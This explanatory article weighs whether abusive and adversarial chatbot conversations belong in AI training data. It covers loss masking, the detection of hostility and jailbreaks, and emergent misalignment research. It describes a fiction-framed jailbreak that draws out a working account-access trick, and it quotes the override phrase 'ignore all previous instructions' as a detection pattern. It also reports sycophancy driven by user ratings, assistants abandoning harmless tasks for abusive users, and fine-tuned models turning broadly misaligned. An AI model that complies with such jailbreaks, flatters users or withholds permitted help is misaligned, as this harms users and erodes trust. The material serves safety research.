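# Whether abusive and adversarial user conversations should be excluded from AI training data

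## How a user's conversation can become training data

Companies that run AI chatbots keep many of the conversations people have with them and train later models on some of those. Most of the conversations are ordinary requests, such as rewriting an email or finding a bug. But people also insult the chatbot, try to trick it into breaking its rules, ask it for harmful material, and occasionally try to corrupt the training itself. The argument for keeping such conversations out of training, known as the hygiene argument, is that a model trained on harmful conversations will pick up harmful behaviour from them. The argument for using them is that they record how people actually attack and mistreat these systems, and developers need that record to defend their models.

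Whether to exclude a conversation depends a good deal on how the developer would use it. A developer can take the whole transcript, a single message or just the rating a user left. They can use any of these to train the chatbot, to train a separate filter, or to test a system without training it.

### An example conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into an ex-partner's email account. The model declines. The user calls it stupid and worthless for several lines, and the model stays polite and declines again. Then the user sends a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. This one presents the request as a scene from a novel. Most of the model's third reply is harmless fiction, but two sentences describe a trick that would work on a real account. The user clicks thumbs up and leaves.

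This conversation is abusive because the user insults the model, and adversarial because the user tries to make the model break its rules. It has three user turns (messages from the person) and three model turns (replies). The developer would want the first two replies but not the third, which is the one with the thumbs up.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the full training record of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At this stage, a chat log is like any other document, and the model learns to predict all of it, including any insults.

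Post-training covers the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to reproduce good answers from humans or existing models. The example conversation could supply three prompts for this stage, and also three answers if the developer carelessly kept them all.

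The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Some developers instead train the chatbot directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The thumbs up in the example would count as evidence that the third reply was good. A reviewer who read the conversation could instead pair the same reply with a refusal and mark the refusal as better.

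Two other uses don't change the chatbot's weights. One is training a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. The classifier needs examples of both, and the jailbreak and the reply to it would enter its training data labeled "harmful". The jailbreak could also be added to a test set, a fixed collection of prompts that a developer runs on each new model. In its account of how it trains its Claude models, Anthropic lists both safety tools and fixed sets of test questions, and adds that the same material may be used at more than one stage.

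### Loss masking

Even when a whole transcript goes into fine-tuning, the model does not necessarily learn to produce every part of it. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next:

$$L = -\sum_{j \in M} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $j$ given the tokens before it, and $M$ is the set of positions included in the loss. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. In pretraining, $M$ covers the whole text. Loss masking limits $M$ to part of the text, usually the model's own replies. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots that play personas, limits it to only the final reply. The model still receives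 the masked text as context but isn't trained to produce it.

With the user turns masked, the example conversation would train a model how to reply after someone calls it stupid, not to call people stupid itself. Which replies it learns from depends on the mask. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common choices for long chats. One trains on every model turn, which here means two sound refusals and one harmful reply. The other trains only on the last model turn, so the model would learn only from the harmful reply unless the developer also cut the chat into shorter examples that end at each earlier reply.

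Masking prompts is a convention that developers sometimes drop. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls it the most common practice and cites evidence that training on prompts as well helps only when prompts are long and answers short, or when examples are few. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports that masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, so the team trained on the prompts too. Learning to predict maths questions is harmless, but a developer who did the same with raw chat logs would also train the model to predict users' insults.

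### Transcript, prompt or rating

Training on a whole transcript means imitating whatever an earlier model wrote, which can make a model worse even when the chats are civil. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that already followed instructions well, to imitate the replies in WildChat conversations. WildChat is a public collection whose makers offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the logs. After training, Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the replies came from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

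The alternative is to keep the user's prompt and discard the old reply. Ettinger and colleagues did this with prompts from WildChat. To fine-tune their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they took 83,054 of these prompts, a little under 4% of the mix, and generated new answers with another model, DeepSeek R1. For preference training, they used 40,701 WildChat prompts and paired an answer from a strong model with one from a far weaker model of the same family.

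In the example, training on the jailbreak and the logged reply would teach a model to comply. If this method replaces the reply with a newly written refusal, the conversation becomes refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how. But if the jailbreak also works on the model that writes the new reply, the training data will still contain a harmful answer.

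A developer can also use only the rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users of a live product will click a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. The paper warns that this reward would mostly favour a positive tone if used alone. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed, along with other changes that had each looked fine separately. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, though a user can also give ratings deliberately to corrupt a model.

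A developer that collects a rating generally holds more than the rating itself, since a thumbs up means little without the reply it refers to. When a Claude user clicks a thumbs up, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's account before using it.

### What "excluded" can mean

A company that promises to exclude abusive conversations from training could be promising several different things.

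| Meaning of "excluded" | What the developer does | What can still happen to the example conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Deletes it or never keeps it | Nothing, and nobody can study the jailbreak later |
| Not used in the main model | Keeps it out of the chatbot's training | A safety classifier can train on the jailbreak and the harmful reply |
| Not used as an answer to imitate | Discards the logged replies as targets | The jailbreak can train the chatbot with a new refusal attached |
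| Not used in any model | Keeps it out of the chatbot and the classifiers | Staff can read it, or investigate the account |
| Used only for testing | Puts it in a test set | Each new model faces the jailbreak before release |

Excluding conversations from the main model's training is different in practice from excluding them from any model's training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists a safety flag (a mark that a conversation may break the usage rules) as a reason the company can use a conversation, separately from the user's permission. The listed uses include training models for the company's Safeguards team.

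Testing can involve very large numbers of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracks categories such as harassment and hate. Developers have to keep test conversations out of training, or a good score may show only that the model has seen the question before. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out post-training data that overlapped with their tests. Testing still shapes a model indirectly, because a developer who sees a new model fail on the novel-scene jailbreak will probably change the training until the model passes.

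### Why developers want user conversations

Users bring a wide variety of real tasks, and they often react when an answer is bad. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 such reactions from WildChat, without paying anyone to compare answers. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of one benchmark, where the best conventional reward model they tested scored 62.8%, but it trailed most of the conventional models on another benchmark. For the same amount of data, reactions from more people produced a better model. But in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

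Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to learn from users' follow-ups without imitating the old replies. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures whether each token of the earlier reply becomes more or less likely. Training then shifts the model's original token probabilities in the same direction. Training on about 14,000 conversations raised the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-4B, the same model that imitation had damaged, from 37.9% to 46.1%, though its performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The researchers warn that the method cannot by itself tell benign from adversarial signals. In the example conversation, the insults come right after a correct refusal, so training on them could well make the model less likely to refuse.

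Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training, beyond the fact that the user complained. They selected conversations from WildChat and another collection, LMSYS-chat-1M, in which users had objected to an answer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers, once from the original request alone and once with the complaint included. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per condition, and GPT-4 graded the results.

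On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, seeing the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons. Vicuna trained on WildChat data rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, seeing the complaint hurt in all four. The same Vicuna model fell from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training, and Mistral fell from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation in the paper is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

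In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute the problem to the grading. They had a model turn 500 good answers to hard prompts into 2,000 faulty ones by making four versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. One error removed the condition from a database command, so the command wiped every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of the fault. The explanation raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller model's by about 32 percentage points. On 1,000 cases with real user feedback, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

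The researchers then asked a strong AI judge to compare the two repairs in cases where only the one made with feedback had worked. On the real conversations, the judge preferred the working repair 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Models were also worse at judging faults they could not fix unaided. If that holds generally, AI graders will undervalue the improvements that come from user feedback.

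This may explain part of the WildBench result, since a model graded that too, but it doesn't overturn it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model. Their real-world results are also less reliable than their synthetic ones, because the automatic check for a successful repair agreed closely with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real cases (0.24). They studied only complaints, not praise, and kept the real complaints that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question, a standard that an insult aimed at a correct refusal would not meet.

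Praise is the more misleading signal. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that some users were congratulating the model for going along with improper requests. Polite users also mislead models, as Kongsilp (2026) showed in *Learning through Discernment* by having small models learn each night from the reactions of simulated users. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the job had been done, 80% of the lessons came from failures that the customer had thanked the model for.

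Complaints about refusals can do disproportionate damage in training. Peng and colleagues found about 572 cases in their data where a user had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. The correction raised how often their smaller reward model ranked refusing a sensitive request higher from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, it also lowered how often the model ranked a helpful answer above a refusal on harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

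## What counts as abusive or adversarial, and how well it can be detected

A developer who wants to exclude abusive and adversarial conversations first has to find them. There are too many conversations for people to read, so software does most of the searching, and developers must define what it should look for. People use the word "abuse" for at least four different things that users do, and a detector built to find one often misses the others.

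### Hostility, coercion, solicitation and corruption

Hostility is insulting, threatening or degrading language aimed at the model. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied messages people sent to three older systems, including a version of the 1960s therapist program ELIZA. The system itself was the target of 92% of the abuse, and more than half of the abusive messages contained sexism or sexual harassment.

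Coercion is pressure on the model to break its rules, even if the tone is friendly. Jailbreaks are the best-known form, but a user can also falsely claim to be a police officer or order the model to answer without warnings.

Solicitation is a request for harmful or toxic content, such as a racist joke or instructions for a crime. It requires neither an insult nor a trick.

Corruption means trying to influence the model's later training, for instance by giving a thumbs up to harmful replies. Each message or rating can look normal, so detecting corruption generally requires comparing many from the same user. Some ordinary misuse is just as hard to see in a single chat. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's account of a tool that groups similar chats, describes a large set of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the usage rules, and Anthropic found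 the misuse only by comparing accounts.

The example conversation about an ex-partner's email account contains at least three of these. The opening request is solicitation, the insults are hostility, and the prompt about a novel is coercion. The thumbs up might be an attempt at corruption or a sign of satisfaction, and it is impossible to tell which from the log.

### Hard cases

If a novelist asks for a villain's threatening speech, the request is neither abusive nor adversarial, because one character is threatening another. It becomes a jailbreak if the story is a pretext for getting a technique that works in real life. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's classifiers made mistakes in both directions. They often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, but they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group that asked for uncensored novels with extreme sexual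 and violent content, and 31% in a group devoted to unconstrained roleplay.

A victim of abuse may paste a partner's messages into a chat and ask how to respond. Philosophers would say the victim is mentioning the abusive words rather than using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether automated systems could make this distinction in replies that quote hate speech to oppose it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When asked only to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 9% of them. Perspective, a widely used moderation service, wrongly flagged 20% based on its toxicity score. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A victim's chat might be easier or harder to classify than these replies.

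A person in crisis who tells a chatbot about plans for self-harm isn't mistreating it, but OpenAI's moderation system has a category for such statements, so a correct flag can have nothing to do with abuse. Moderation systems also differ widely in how much of this sort of material they flag. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three of them on 258 transcripts of counselling between humans. OpenAI's system flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised advice, which counsellors routinely give. Of the counsellors' replies that were toxic or inappropriate, the three systems caught only 9%, 3% and 34% respectively.

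Safety researchers produce text that looks like an attack because they work with attacks. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 highly toxic conversations and found one in which the user had asked a model to rate other people's messages for toxicity. OpenAI's moderation system had scored that request as toxic, along with a programmer's question about JavaScript, "how can I remove these children?" Newer classifiers still make such errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one called WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". A researcher who tries a real jailbreak on a model is having an adversarial conversation, whatever the motive, and the text may be identical to an attacker's.

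A customer who calls the model useless is being hostile to it, unlike one who swears in frustration about a broken product. Even trained annotators find the boundary difficult. The eight gender studies students who labelled messages for Cercas Curry and colleagues disagreed over whether "wtf" was explicit abuse or not abuse. Their agreement was 0.69 on whether a message was abusive and 0.46 on how severe it was, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers add that a speaker's background affects whether words are offensive, which is one reason filters can misjudge minority dialects.

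Assistants can respond very differently to abusive users, even when the request is harmless. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks in coding, writing, planning and factual questions, and made the user more abusive over five messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases. Claude Fable 5 always remained available but did any work related to the task in only 7 of 48 cases, while Grok 4.5 did so in 44. Deleting all of these conversations for abuse would remove the useful answers along with the abrupt exits.

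### An audit of 777,453 conversations

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) measures how often users mistreat models and how well two detectors find it. It uses the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which cover 25 models and about 1.5 million user turns. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations between April and August 2023 from a free website where people try out and compare models.

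The first detector is a list of word patterns in eight categories, mostly phrases addressed to the model, such as "ignore all previous instructions". In long messages, most patterns count only near the beginning or end, because the middle is often pasted text. The second is the set of OpenAI moderation labels that came with the data. These cover harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, whoever the target is.

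At least one of the two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns, and 6.82% of conversations contained a flagged turn. But the detectors rarely flagged the same turns. The patterns matched 31,755 turns, and only 3,240 of those also had a harassment or hate label. The kappa between the two detectors was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

To estimate precision, the share of flags that were genuine, the researchers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample from each category. A flag counted as genuine only if the user was speaking in their own voice and to the model, which ruled out quotations, fiction and code.

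| Word-pattern category | Share of user turns matched | Precision | Genuine share of user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak phrases | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Insults | 0.09% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.02% | 49.3% | 0.01% |

The remaining categories, identity hate and false claims of authority, were too rare to affect the totals. Genuine profanity, insults and threats made up about 0.13% of turns. Jailbreaks and sexual requests were several times as common.

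The moderation labels did much worse at finding hostility. Zeng and colleagues found that among turns that had a harassment or hate label but matched no word pattern, only 8.1% were aimed at the model. Most of the others were requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes. Schneider and colleagues disagreed with the same labels in only 8% of the toxic conversations they read, but they were checking whether the text was toxic, not whether it was directed at the model. A classifier can be fairly good at detecting toxic text and still be nearly useless for detecting hostility toward the model.

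Jailbreaks tended to come at the start of a conversation. The patterns for coercion matched 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second messages, which suggests that many users arrived with a prepared prompt. Overall, 37.4% of flagged turns exactly repeated an earlier one, and the 6,403 jailbreak matches contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found similar repetition in *WildChat*, where one jailbreak circulating online appeared 3,903 times from 211 users. A developer who counts attacks without removing duplicates will overestimate how many different ones there are.

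Hostile language instead became more common as a session went on. The patterns for profanity, insults, threats and hate matched 0.84% of first messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Long conversations may attract angrier people, so the researchers also looked only at conversations with at least twelve user turns. There the rate rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. But most of these matches are profanity, and the judge accepted only about one profanity match in nine. Some of the increase could also come from long roleplay sessions.

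Frustration with bad answers is a likely cause of the rest. The user's next message matched a hostile pattern after 3.16% of replies in which the model apologised and 1.66% of other replies. More than half of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. The link persisted when Zeng and colleagues excluded refusals and when they excluded conversations with jailbreaks, but only an experiment could show that apologies provoke users. If bad answers are the cause, deleting hostile conversations would also delete some of the clearest records of the model's failures.

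The share of conversations with a harassment or hate label ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Much of this difference was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The highest rate for first messages was about 36 times the lowest, or 15 times after removing duplicates, compared with about 7 times for later messages. The models therefore differed mainly in who used them and what those users requested. These labels seldom indicate hostility toward the model, so the gap probably reflects requests for toxic content more than insults.

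### What a filter would delete and miss

The 4.96% figure includes every moderation label, even those for sexual content or self-harm. To estimate mistreatment of the model, Zeng and colleagues used only the word patterns and the harassment and hate labels, which together flagged about 45,000 of the 1.5 million turns, or 3.00%. Multiplying the number of flagged turns in each group by that group's precision gives the number that were genuine.

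| Flagged by | Turns | Precision | Genuine mistreatment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 | 17,252 |
| Harassment or hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 | 12,171 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 | 2,106 |
| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 | 31,529 |

The result is about 13,500 genuine cases, or 0.90% of user turns (95% confidence interval: 0.82% to 0.99%). "Mistreatment" here includes insults, jailbreaks and pressure for sexual content.

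A rule that deleted everything flagged would therefore be wrong about seven times in ten. It would remove erotic fiction, quoted text, and classification tasks containing the words "yes or no", which match one of the patterns for demands. A developer might want to remove some of the 31,500 other turns, such as the requests for racist jokes, but would need a different justification.

Requiring both detectors to agree reduces the deletions to 3,240 and raises precision to 35.0%, from 8.1% with the moderation labels alone. However, it is no better than using the word patterns alone, and it leaves 12,336 of the 13,470 genuine cases in the data. The comparison with the word patterns is rough because the judge accepted any genuine jailbreak or sexual request when checking the patterns, but only content aimed at the model when checking turns flagged by both.

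Choosing categories by their precision works better than the agreement rule. Deleting only the 6,403 turns that matched jailbreak phrases would remove about 5,300 genuine cases, almost five times as many as the agreement rule, and would wrongly delete about 1,100 turns instead of 2,100. But jailbreaks are also the messages a developer might most want to keep for teaching a model to refuse.

All of these rules also miss mistreatment that neither detector flagged. One of the researchers read 29 unflagged turns and found mistreatment in four, or 13.8%, with a confidence interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. About 1.42 million turns were unflagged, so even the low end of the interval would mean some 78,000 missed cases, far more than the 13,500 found. The sample is too small to rely on, and it came from one part of the dataset. All four cases involved solicitation or pressure in roleplay, so they are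 little help in estimating how many insults the detectors missed.

In the example conversation, the word patterns would probably match the insults. The opening request contains no hostile language, and the 2023 moderation labels had no category for advice on committing crimes, though OpenAI has since added one. The novel-scene prompt might avoid every stock jailbreak phrase. In that case, a filter that deleted only flagged turns would remove the insults but keep the jailbreak and the reply that contains a working trick.

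Deleting the whole conversation would remove the trick but also two correct refusals. In the audited data, deleting every conversation with any flag would remove about 53,000 conversations. Flagging the model's replies doesn't solve this either. OpenAI warns that its moderation system can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, and advises developers to use the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions.

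### Other traffic and newer detectors

The audit's percentages can't serve as rates for an ordinary chatbot today, because it covers only English messages from 2023 and many visitors to the model-comparison site had come to probe the models. The percentages also depend heavily on the AI judge, which read each message without the rest of the conversation and saw only the first 600 characters of long messages. In a blind check of 107 items, one of the researchers agreed with the judge on 83% to 100%, depending on the task. But profanity was the only word-pattern category in that check, so no human has confirmed the high precision for jailbreaks.

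Other collections give different rates, and their detectors also flag different turns. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 6.05% of user turns and Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked turns that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so requiring both detectors to flag a turn would have missed real cases there too.

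*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two detectors to more recent chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, running up to October 2025. The rates were lower, at 2.9% for OpenAI's system and 4.1% for Detoxify. However, the collection contains only chats that users chose to share publicly, and people are probably less likely to share embarrassing ones. Both studies measured toxic language in general rather than hostility toward the model.

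Detectors have improved since 2023, but their categories still don't match the distinctions that matter here. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the company's current moderation model a score of 0.83 for harassment and 0.64 for threatening harassment. The score combines precision with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. The tests date from 2024, and the harassment category still covers any target. Detectors built for social media did badly on real chatbot prompts in *ToxicChat* (2023), so performance on other kinds of text is a poor guide to performance on chatbot conversations.

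A specialised safety classifier may not screen for rudeness. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often missed targeted insults and profanity that Llama 4 caught, even though the instructions defined them as violations.

Developers also disagree about what a filter should catch. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent safety policies across test sets and classifiers. Some test sets accept borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others treat similar prompts as ones to block before the model sees them. Two developers who promise to exclude "unsafe" conversations can therefore end up with quite different training data.

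## Whether training on harmful conversations makes a model worse

The hygiene argument has four premises:

1. A model reproduces the behaviour in its training data.
2. Harmful conversations contain behaviour that nobody wants a model to reproduce.
3. Even a small amount of this behaviour does damage, or it spreads to unrelated behaviour.
4. Filtering removes the cause at an acceptable cost.

The next section covers the premise about filtering. The other premises all have some supporting evidence, but most of it concerns bad replies from the model rather than abuse from users.

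### Chatbots that learned from people

The best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it after it began posting racist and toxic comments. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), a study of toxic replies from later chatbots, mentions the episode. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users but never published a technical account of how Tay learned from them. Users could also tell Tay to repeat a phrase, which it could do without learning anything. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many of the offensive posts came from learning, so Tay is weak evidence for the first premise.

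Si and colleagues provide better evidence. They sent a million comments from 4chan's politics board to two chatbots whose pretraining data included a large collection of Reddit discussions. A small version of Meta's BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 11% of the toxic comments and 7% of the others, and TwitterBot did so for about 15% and 4%. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), a paper on training models with examples of what not to say, offers an explanation. People on the internet often answer one toxic statement with another, and a dialogue model trained on their exchanges tends to do the same.

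Wrong labels can also make a model worse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a safety classifier on messages that simulated users had labeled safe or unsafe. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing suspicious users and messages lowered it to 12%. The training set had only about 200 messages, so a few wrong labels could have a large effect.

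### What the model says in hostile conversations

In the Reddit exchanges, the model learned to produce the toxic reply. When someone insults a chatbot, the chatbot's reply is usually much better than the insult.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, compared users' messages with the chatbot's in conversations between the public and Meta's BlenderBot 3. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which put about 30% of participants in the adversarial group. In these conversations, crowdworkers judged 23.0% of the users' messages inappropriate, but only 2.4% of the chatbot's.

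Hostile users got worse replies. In ordinary conversations, only 0.6% of the chatbot's messages were inappropriate, and crowdworkers rated 85.5% of its messages good. In adversarial conversations, they rated 77.2% good. But most of the bad replies were nonsensical, off topic or unresponsive rather than offensive.

Xu and colleagues then used the conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. A reward model scored the replies, and training made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, and the new model also gave safer replies in challenging situations. The method relied on paid workers' judgements of which replies were good, so the results don't show what happens when a developer trains a model to imitate every reply.

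Training a model to copy all of a current assistant's replies would also be risky. In the example conversation, those include the reply with the working trick. Some failures are less obvious. Guey and colleagues found that some assistants stopped doing harmless tasks for abusive users, and a model trained on those transcripts could learn to stop helping anyone who swears at it.

### Emergent misalignment

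An experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025 is the strongest evidence that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

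*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then trained models on them. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct answers did not. Asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder for filters to find.

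The effect also appears in models from other developers besides OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. An AI judge rated between 17% and 35% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers from the same fields. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misalignment rose from 0% to 40.7% in the larger Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial advice.

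These rates depend on the questions asked. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but varied from question to question. Developers can't infer how often ordinary users would see bad answers from a rate based on eight questions chosen to provoke them.

#### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, which can include imitating a malicious character. Such a character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model may too.

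To test this, the researchers looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after training on bad answers. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was especially active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

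The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to play a character. This somewhat supports the worry about adversarial conversations, since the feature that carries emergent misalignment is active on text that users send. However, training on a jailbreak doesn't necessarily strengthen a feature that is active while the model reads it. If the reply is a refusal, training could well weaken the feature.

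*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. The researchers had models answer questionnaires while playing various people. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers were more extreme, and models playing the same character answered the same question less consistently. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because a model could both favour a bad character and become worse at portraying others.

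#### Whether chat logs resemble the bad data

Human-written text has so far produced little or no emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code from real projects, wrong answers to maths problems and faulty answers to general questions. After excluding incoherent models, they found misalignment below 1%. Vetter and colleagues took web pages that strongly activated the harmful features and turned them into answers to prompts, keeping the original content and tone. Training on these mostly made the models incoherent. But when they trained models on new prompts and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages, up to 10.4% of a model's replies were misaligned, and most of its replies remained coherent.

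The researchers don't know whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused the difference. But a chat log has both, since a model writes the replies to a user's messages. The harmful reply in the example conversation is therefore closer to the dangerous kind of training data than a toxic web page is.

In most of these experiments, the user asks an ordinary question and the answer secretly harms them, whereas in a successful jailbreak the user asks for something harmful and gets it. Betley and colleagues had users request insecure code for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and found that the model did become misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose. Training on harmful answers may therefore do less damage when the user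 asked for them, but it can still make a model misaligned.

### How much bad data it takes

Several groups, including Wang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues, have mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on five different mixtures. Parekh (2026) also varied the proportions in *CANARY*, a study of how to detect contaminated training data in small models.

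| Study | Bad examples | What the researchers measured | Lowest share with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Answers to general questions | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Answers to general questions | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial, health or legal advice | Answers to general questions | Above 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Answers to the same kind of questions, formatted like code | 5% |
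| Parekh | Harmful medical advice | Answers to medical questions, with differences amplified | 7.5% |
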